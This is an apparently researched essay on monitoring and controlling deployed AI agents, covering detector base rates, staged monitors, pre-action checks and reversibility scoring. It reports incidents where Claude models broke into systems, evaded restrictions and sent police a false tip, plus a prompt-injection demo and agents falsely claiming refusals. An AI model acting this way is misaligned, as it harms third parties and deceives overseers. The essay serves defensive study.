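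Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects about ten records. He groups the records into 100,000 events. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand then produces 100 false alarms a day, so at most 2% of alarms indicate real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, about two-thirds do. If detection falls to 70%, the share drops only to 58%. A detector's false-alarm rate matters far more than its detection rate, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong.

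Better technology hasn't removed the base-rate problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) concludes that it is still in effect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) deals with attackers who use legitimate tools already on a computer, so their commands resemble an administrator's. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They would still rather have analysts sort through extra alerts than miss real attacks. That makes sense when one miss can be disastrous, provided the organisation can afford the analysts.

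All of this assumes that harmful sessions usually look unusual. If they look ordinary, the detector flags them at the same 1% rate as other sessions. It then catches 0.1 of the ten harmful sessions on average and still raises 10,000 false alarms. Its harm-weighted recall is no better than that of a cost trigger unrelated to harm.

The underlying difficulty is that an anomaly detector finds unusual activity, while the people who use it want to find malicious activity. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this difference a "semantic gap" in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on network security. Unusual usage or spending is not always a problem. A company launching a product may use ten times as many tokens as usual, and Jason Lemkin's Replit charges jumped while he was happy with the agent's work.

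### Richer features and separate baselines

A provider could refine these detectors by combining several features and comparing each customer with its own past. A jump from $12 to $60 a day might be a sign of theft if it is unusual for that account, even though it wouldn't stand out among the provider's customers.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the provider adds another signal with the same 90% and 1% rates and reviews only sessions that trigger both. If the signals are independent, about eight of the ten harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones will trigger both. A couple of people could review the roughly 108 alerts a day.

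Real signals are rarely independent, though. A product launch raises spending, session length and the number of tool calls at once, so harmless sessions will trigger two signals together much more often than one time in 10,000. The combined test also works only if the harmful sessions are unusual on both signals. If they are ordinary on one of them, the test catches only 0.09 of the ten on average.

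Separate baselines also have weaknesses. A new customer has no history, and a newly released model may change everyone's usage at once. Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually train a detector to treat illicit activity as normal. Some data may also be unavailable. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse-monitoring logs, and in Zavrak's tests, a detector that didn't use content was not much better than guessing.

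Even so, a detector with the right history might have prevented the best-known accident. If PocketOS's API token had only ever managed web domains, a detector at Railway that kept a history for each token could have recognised the deletion as the token's first and held the command until someone at PocketOS confirmed it. I think this is a strong point in favour of anomaly detection, but the useful feature was the type of action the credential had performed before. Anthropic's token count and PocketOS's bill would not have helped.

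A detector misses a harmful action when it matches a routine one in every feature the detector uses. For example, an agent might delete old test databases every night, using the same credential and command. If it deletes the live database by mistake one night, only the 36-character identifier is different. Flagging every identifier the agent hasn't deleted before would raise an alarm every night, because each test database has a new one. CrowdStrike's faulty update was similar, because the company regularly sent out files of that kind. To tell the harmful action from the routine one, someone has to find out which database the identifier refers to, or what the file will do to the computers that load it.

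## Monitoring what deployed models say and do

Deployment monitoring is meant to assess what an agent's actions mean, whereas anomaly detection measures only how unusual they are. The monitor is usually another language model, with written instructions about what counts as harmful. It reads the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and sometimes the agent's reasoning. It can therefore pass an unusual action that makes sense in context, such as the first deletion a customer has ever requested. If half of a company's agents bypassed the same restriction every day, an anomaly detector would come to treat this as normal, but a monitor could still flag every case.

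A monitor still needs the right information. For the nightly clean-up job, it can't recognise the live database's identifier without a way to look it up.

### From log to decision

Most monitoring systems work in stages, because a model good enough to judge difficult cases costs too much to run on everything. The operator first logs what the model reads, writes and does. A cheaper classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then checks the whole log. It may be a search for telltale strings, a small language model, or a probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while producing its answer and so adds almost no computation. A stronger model reads whatever the classifier flags, and a person reviews the cases that still seem serious or unclear. The operator can then block the action, end the task, suspend the account, or notify the victim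 or the authorities.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The company ran the search after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

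The cost of that search isn't public, but a rough calculation shows why it had a first stage. Anthropic charges customers $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads. At that price, if the average transcript has 50,000 tokens, reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost about $3.7 million, and reading all 481 million would cost about $190 million. Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers do, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same.

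This design is weak because a harmful case must be flagged at every stage to reach someone who can act on it. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful sessions, the stronger model recognises 90% of those, and the human reviewer agrees in 90% of the remaining cases, the system catches 77% of harmful sessions. The later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the first stage missed.

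Monitoring can also fail because human reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's training environments, the simulated tasks used to train its models, for flaws that reward cheating. By spring 2026 the monitors were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. They were checking training tasks, not customers' activity, but anyone who reads a long queue of mostly false alarms is likely to make the same mistake.

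### Spending a fixed review budget

A strong monitor that reads everything an agent reads can cost about as much as the agent's own reading, so operators look for ways to have the monitor read less.

Monitoring teams can sample sessions at random. This is as likely to pick a cheap session as an expensive one, but a 1% sample catches only 1% of the harm on average. They can also shorten what the monitor reads. Leaving out the long files an agent opened, while keeping every tool call, probably makes harmful commands only slightly harder to detect. Reading only the end of each session is much riskier, since a harmful command, such as a deletion, may have come in the middle. They can also rank sessions by priority and read down the list until the money runs out.

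Ranking sessions for review by length or spending turns the monitor back into a cost trigger, because it then reads only the expensive ones. Long sessions do give an agent more chances to go wrong, and their length is already in the billing records, but even a monitor that is good at detecting harm can't detect it in sessions it doesn't read.

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day. Checking costs $8 per million tokens, and the company has $800 a day to spend on it. (All the figures except the token price are invented.)

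| Type of session | Number per day | Tokens each | Cost to check each | Possible loss | Chance of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding jobs in a test environment | 200 | 2 million | $16 | $500 | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary office tasks | 9,700 | 50,000 | $0.40 | $100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Short jobs on the live customer database | 100 | 20,000 | $0.16 | $5 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Checking everything would cost $7,096 a day. The expected loss is the number of sessions times the chance of a loss times its size. It is $1,000 for the coding jobs, $97 for the office tasks and $50,000 for the database jobs.

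If the company checks the longest sessions first, $800 pays to check 50 coding jobs. Even if the monitor stops every harmful action in those jobs, it prevents $250 of expected loss, or about 0.5% of the total. Picking sessions at random would do better, because $800 would cover about 11% of them.

If the company starts with the sessions that could do the most damage, it can check all 100 database jobs for $16 and 49 coding jobs with the other $784. These sessions account for $50,245 of expected loss, or 98% of the total. Ranking by length does very badly even though this example favours it by making the coding jobs a hundred times more likely to go wrong. The estimates of possible loss don't need to be accurate. If the database were worth $500,000 instead of $5 million, the order would be the same.

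The example assumes that the company knows in advance which sessions can reach the database. The PocketOS agent found its powerful credential partway through a routine job in a test environment, so its session would have started in the first row of the table, with a possible loss of $500. A priority based on potential damage has to change when the agent's access changes, so a monitor cheap enough to run on every session has to check for new credentials and destructive commands.

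### Checking before or after the action

Reviewing an agent's logs can keep it from repeating a harmful action, but can't stop the first one. If a flawed agent makes one harmful mistake a day, a nightly review limits the total to one or two, while a review that takes eleven weeks allows about eighty. Log review therefore works well when each mistake is small. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database in nine seconds, a later review can do little more than help the owner find out sooner.

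Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block an action, such as classifiers and the review of code changes before they take effect. It also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. That seems right, since a safety case that depends on catching a problem the next day doesn't apply to irreversible actions.

Tool calls are easy to check in advance because a command does nothing until other software runs it. In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its testing environments that looks for models trying to escape or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

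Checking each tool call before it runs adds delay and uses compute. If each check takes two seconds, a task with 1,000 tool calls takes 33 minutes longer. If each check also reads 20,000 tokens of context, the checks cost $160 at $8 per million tokens. Storing the context between checks could reduce that to around $4, plus the cost of reading any new context. Checking only the calls that look irreversible would cost even less. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, 0.8% looked irreversible. At that rate, the task would need eight checks, which would add 16 seconds, though a classifier that uses little compute would first have to identify the right eight calls.

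The best published figures on overhead come from classifiers that check text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests, above all about chemical and biological weapons. On a large set of artificial attempts to get around the model's safety training, the system cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

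In Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of one large classifier that read every exchange in full. With computing needs that low, a chatbot operator has little reason to monitor only a sample of exchanges.

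Commands are harder to judge than requests for weapons advice, because a deletion that is right in one place can be disastrous in another. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a two-stage check on a coding agent's actions before they run. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, or about four in a task with 1,000 actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A check that stops four out of five such actions is very valuable, but a company whose only backup is on the same server as its data shouldn't rely on it alone.

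### Incidents that monitoring missed

Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of its own failures in 2026. These accounts show how monitoring works inside a large AI company, although its tests push models much harder than most customers do, and some tests run without the usual safeguards.

The four break-ins that led to the 481-million-transcript search happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. In the partner's setup, Claude was told that it had no internet access when in fact it did. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It searched for break-ins in July because OpenAI had disclosed one. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The fourth incident,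 from January, was in that group. Anthropic identified it only after staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a different set of problems. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

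The best-known case occurred on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The message was about 35 words long, so writing it cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

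Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions for the test. They told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A cost signal or an anomaly detector probably wouldn't have flagged the tip, because filling in a short form is ordinary in such a test. A monitor that only checked whether Claude had followed its instructions might not have flagged it either. Catching it would have required a monitor that could assess how a false tip might affect a murder investigation.

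According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the message until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they described as two months, "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, was the only check that worked in time.

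Anthropic replied that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, and said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

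The false murder tip ended up as spam and did little damage, which is about the best outcome it could have had. That is weak evidence of how well the monitoring worked, because Anthropic would have found out no sooner if the form had gone straight to a detective.

### METR's review

On October 20, the outside evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" earlier in the year.

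METR's best guess was that the risk is indeed low, mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

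METR calls its review relatively lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic has since announced that outside evaluators will get more access, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

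METR's doubts matter because published monitoring results can look reassuring when the monitor has missed harmful actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that after-the-fact monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and making unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates include only what the monitor caught, so a monitor that missed nine workarounds out of ten would report a tenth of the true rate. To learn how much it misses, the operator has to test it on cases already known to be harmful.

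### Activity that no monitor reads

Failing to monitor some conversations at all can be worse than monitoring them with a classifier that makes mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself but had not noticed it for eleven months. The classifiers could not flag anything in those 133 million conversations, however well they had performed in published tests.

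The same risk report describes gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover all employees, or all use on sensitive computing clusters. One incident left no monitoring record. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. An unmonitored 5% of an organisation's activity could account for most of the possible harm if it includes agents on the most sensitive systems, though it may not matter much if it is staff drafting emails. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models.

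Some gaps in monitoring exist for good reasons. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and business customers send code and private records. A provider that reads all of this for safety also has to store at least some of it, and stored data can be stolen or demanded as evidence in court. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

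Providers can intrude less on users' privacy by letting software do most of the reading, showing staff only flagged cases, and deleting logs after a fixed time. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model summarises conversations without identifying details and groups the summaries, so analysts can see patterns of use without reading anyone's chat. This helps analysts find new kinds of misuse, but it doesn't help stop an individual agent from deleting a database, because a monitor has to read that agent's commands to judge them.

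Deleting logs quickly also makes harm harder to discover later. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later because it still had the transcripts. If a customer has arranged for a provider to keep no records, an automatic check can still run while the model is working, but nobody can search later for harms the check wasn't designed to find.

Customers can avoid much of this conflict by monitoring their own agents. A company already has the right to read what its agents do with its data, and unlike the provider, it can find out which database is live. Large companies may find monitoring easy, but a small firm like PocketOS is less likely to have anyone to set it up, so it depends on whatever its suppliers turn on by default.

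Providers can't monitor or meter downloaded models that run on other people's computers. A responsible company can add its own monitor, but a criminal won't, and may also remove any safeguards built into the model.

The systems that such a model acts on can still do some checking. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion from its own security data without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the Philadelphia tip site filtered out a false message without knowing that a model had written it. Railway can hold a deletion for 48 hours whether the command came from Claude, a downloaded model or an employee, because it can see the command and what it would destroy without reading the conversation that led to it.

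## Judging an action by the damage it could do

Companies can apply the principle behind Railway's hold on deletions to everything an agent does, and decide how closely to check each action based on the damage it could do.

The damage an action could do depends partly on the type of operation, since deleting a record or paying an invoice can do harm that reading one usually can't. It also depends on the target, which may be test data or a company's only copy of its accounts. The agent's privileges limit the damage, because a mistaken command fails if the agent's credential doesn't allow the operation. The damage also depends on how many people the action affects, whether anyone can undo it, and how fast the effects spread. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, reached millions of computers before the company withdrew it.

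Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that combines several factors but does not count the tokens or money an action uses. Overwriting a scratch file in the agent's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one a business runs on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

### Five levels of reversibility

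Reversibility is hard to judge because "undo" can mean several things. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1 | Putting back a saved earlier state that the user can restore alone, before any outsider sees the change | Editing a private file after copying it | Act, then notify |
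| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost and an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

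*POLAR* (2026) turns a similar classification into a score between 0 and 1. A tool call with an exact inverse scores w, a weight taken from the tool's description. A call that the agent can only compensate for scores w × (1 − l), where l is the weight of the loss that remains, so w = 0.9 and l = 0.3 give a score of 0.63. A call that permanently uses something up, or that has effects outside the system, scores 0.

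The check for potential damage has to come before the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has done something that needs compensation, no better model or plan can remove that need. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it explains why a smarter agent can still be stuck with an early mistake.

Restoring a backup can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it afterwards, and then restored the backup. In all eight tests with a later change, restoring it erased that person's work. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to sort out. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

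### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to seek approval when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of a review, including the delay.

Suppose an agent sends a 100-token command to delete a database. The command is the same for a test copy and for the production database except for the identifier. (Apart from the cost of writing the command, the figures are invented.)

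| | Test copy | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the command | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Privileges | Credential can delete it | Credential can delete it |
| People affected | One developer | 50,000 customers |
| Reversibility | Half an hour to rebuild | No other copy |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds |
| Loss if it's a mistake | $50 | $2 million |
| Probability of a mistake | 1% | 1% |
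| Expected loss | $0.50 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a review | $2 | $2 |
| Decision | Go ahead | Ask first |

A cost signal gives both deletions the same score. Under the rule, they differ by a factor of 40,000, so the rule can work even with very bad estimates. The company would still review the production deletion even if its estimate of the expected loss were a thousand times too high.

If the company keeps a backup elsewhere and restoring it costs $5,000 in lost business, the expected loss from the production deletion falls from $20,000 to $50. A 1% chance that the backup doesn't work raises the expected loss to about $250. Four-fifths of that comes from the chance of a failed backup, so testing the backup is worth more than refining the other estimates.

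As the PocketOS deletion showed, estimating the loss requires looking up what the identifier refers to rather than relying on the agent's description of the task.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million the same as a guaranteed loss of $20,000. A company that couldn't survive losing $2 million should be more careful than the rule implies. It can require approval for any action that might put it out of business, however unlikely a mistake seems. That way, it also doesn't have to estimate a very small probability.

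### Limits that need no estimate of harm

Most practical controls work without anyone calculating the damage from a particular action.

A narrow credential allows only the operations that a task needs. If PocketOS's credential had worked only for web domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent believed. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a coding agent loaded a file of reusable instructions, followed a command hidden in it, and deleted a table of insurance claims from a production database. Migdal wrote the account for a security vendor, and the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens. But read-only access to the database would have prevented the loss even if nobody recognised the bad instruction. Migdal instead recommends a platform that judges the intent of each operation, which is harder than restricting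 access.

Some companies set an agent's limits by location. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a service for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because they could otherwise change their own permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic approval treats only the working folder and the code repositories linked to it as trusted until the user adds others.

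To require confirmation before destructive operations, software needs only a list of them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this safeguard on agents that had done correct work and were then falsely accused of error. With no safeguard, the agents damaged their work by over-correcting in 41.9% of cases. The rate fell to 11.9% when the software held back deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

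A delay like Railway's is just as easy to apply and gives the owner time to object. It helps little if nobody notices the deletion, and it doesn't help with a leaked password.

To set a transaction limit, someone has to decide how much the company can afford to lose, but no one has to assess each payment. The limit should cover total spending as well as single payments, since an agent limited to $500 at a time can still lose $500,000 in a thousand payments. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models in a simulated test tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

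Separate backups don't require an estimate either, but the agent's credentials must not give access to them. If one command can delete both the original data and the backup, the backup adds almost no margin for error.

### How well models recognise a dangerous step

If agents reliably stopped before harmful actions, companies would need fewer of these controls. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting evidence, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25%.

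On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back in only 59% of the cases where they should have. They were no more cautious when the action would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required information. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have held back, they took the action or delivered the answer, then told the user they had refused. Newer models may do better, but in this group, being good at completing tasks did not make models good at knowing when to stop.

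An agent may also recognise a harm and cause it anyway. *SEAM* (2026) showed agents the web pages from a task and asked whether anything should stop them from confirming an action. Agents that had flagged a harm when asked still went on to confirm the action during the task. Asking this question first reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

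More specific questions seem to work better. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent predicts what an action will do, lists particular ways the prediction could be wrong, and tests each one without changing anything. Compared with the best alternative, this raised success on difficult app-based tasks by 14.9 percentage points with reasoning on and 25.2 points with it off. These gains are in completed tasks, so they show fewer wrong actions in general, but not necessarily fewer disasters.

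A separate checker doesn't have to share the agent's goal of finishing the task. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check each tool action before it runs. On two test sets with planted malicious instructions, the checker cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points.

Checkers already in commercial products did much worse on ordinary requests with unclear limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Across the three products, the agents attempted 143 actions outside the permitted scope. The checkers approved 54% of these in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, and also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions.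 (Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so this isn't a fair ranking.)

Most of the failures came from missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but didn't say to delete only the user's own files. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added the rules, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked 2% or 3% of permitted ones. Stronger checking models didn't consistently help. With the rules stated from the start, the agents attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

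These are best-case results, because the added rules were the same ones the researchers used to judge the actions. A real user may not think of the rule that matters. Still, adding one sentence about whose files an agent can delete is much cheaper than using a better model and seems to help more.

Anthropic's own tests support this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's checker had detected the danger in most of the missed cases that staff examined, but had wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history.

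### Two formal measures of side effects

Someone writing rules for an agent can't list everything it shouldn't break. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have looked for a general measure of disruption that designers could subtract from the reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an agent's behaviour has put out of reach. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. Relative reachability compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, b:

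penalty = (1 / N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. In a simpler version, R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. If there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, an action that makes four of them unreachable has a penalty of 0.4, and one that makes a single state unreachable has a penalty of 0.1.

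Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. An agent with no penalty took the short route, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, failed because it penalized both pushes by the maximum amount.

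Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it as

penalty = Σ |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty / Σ Q(nothing)

Each sum covers a set of auxiliary goals. Q(a) is the most reward the agent could expect for an auxiliary goal if it takes action a now, Q(nothing) is the most it could expect if it waits, and λ controls how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three goals by waiting, but 10, 3 and 7 after the action. The penalty adds up the absolute differences, 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. Dividing by 24, the total from waiting, gives 0.25, and with λ at 0.67, the agent's reward falls by about 0.17.

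The auxiliary goals can be random. As few as five were enough in the gridworlds, apparently because breaking something useful makes many goals harder to achieve. The penalty also covers gains in ability, so an agent can't benefit from disabling its off-switch.

The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change. In a simulated restaurant, agents with this baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

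If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, as it would have if the agent had never acted.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems in these tests. Turner and colleagues' full method, which uses this baseline and looks several steps ahead, passed all five of their gridworlds. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, because most of the effect came later. The baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it.

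The idea applies well to a production database, since deleting the only copy makes many useful states unreachable, while deleting a test copy makes few unreachable. But nobody can list all the states of a company's computers, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. This makes the penalty practical but brings back the need for judgment.

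### One command, different effects

A checker that reads only the command can't always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code because a project file defines "clean" differently.

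Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy. It records which files changed and what the command tried to send over the network, then gives a short summary to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier copy.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool and 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. With Claude Code's automatic approval, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the summary, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. On another set of tests, Caper cost 1.9 cents per task, versus 1.7 cents for the approving model alone, and a typical approval took about three seconds.

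A trial run can't show everything, because a tool might behave differently the second time and nobody can rehearse a real payment or email in an isolated copy. For actions like these, the checker needs facts about the target. Anthropic's checker now looks up whether a code repository is public before an agent uploads to it, and checks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

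### Small steps and leaked information

Harm can build up over steps that each look minor. In Migdal's demonstration, reading a ticket, loading an instruction file and connecting to a database were all routine. An attacker could also split a harmful change into several innocent-looking commands, a tactic Wu and colleagues did not test.

A checker can deal with some of this by recording the whole session. Waghmare and Sufi use this record to catch leaks. Once an agent has read any data, their rule treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded test runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval for every change but allowed all reading. In 1,209 harmless runs,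 it added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data out. Such a visit changes nothing on the user's computer, so a measure based only on changes to files would score it zero. The results come from replaying old records, so they don't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

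Sending information can also do harm that no backup can undo. Anthropic's checker is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do it has to run the command personally or turn automatic approval off. Rules about destinations work well for secrets, but they wouldn't have stopped the false murder tip, because it went to the right place. Only a check of the message itself could have caught it.

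### When raters disagree

Two careful people can score the same action differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the differences were about whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure, or whose help the recovery would need. This wasn't an independent test, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved AI-proposed ratings for most of the tools.

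The standard labels that developers give their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", are not enough to judge the damage an action could do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a survey of 98,291 tools that found such labels common but too coarse. Waghmare and Sufi could compare labels with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118.

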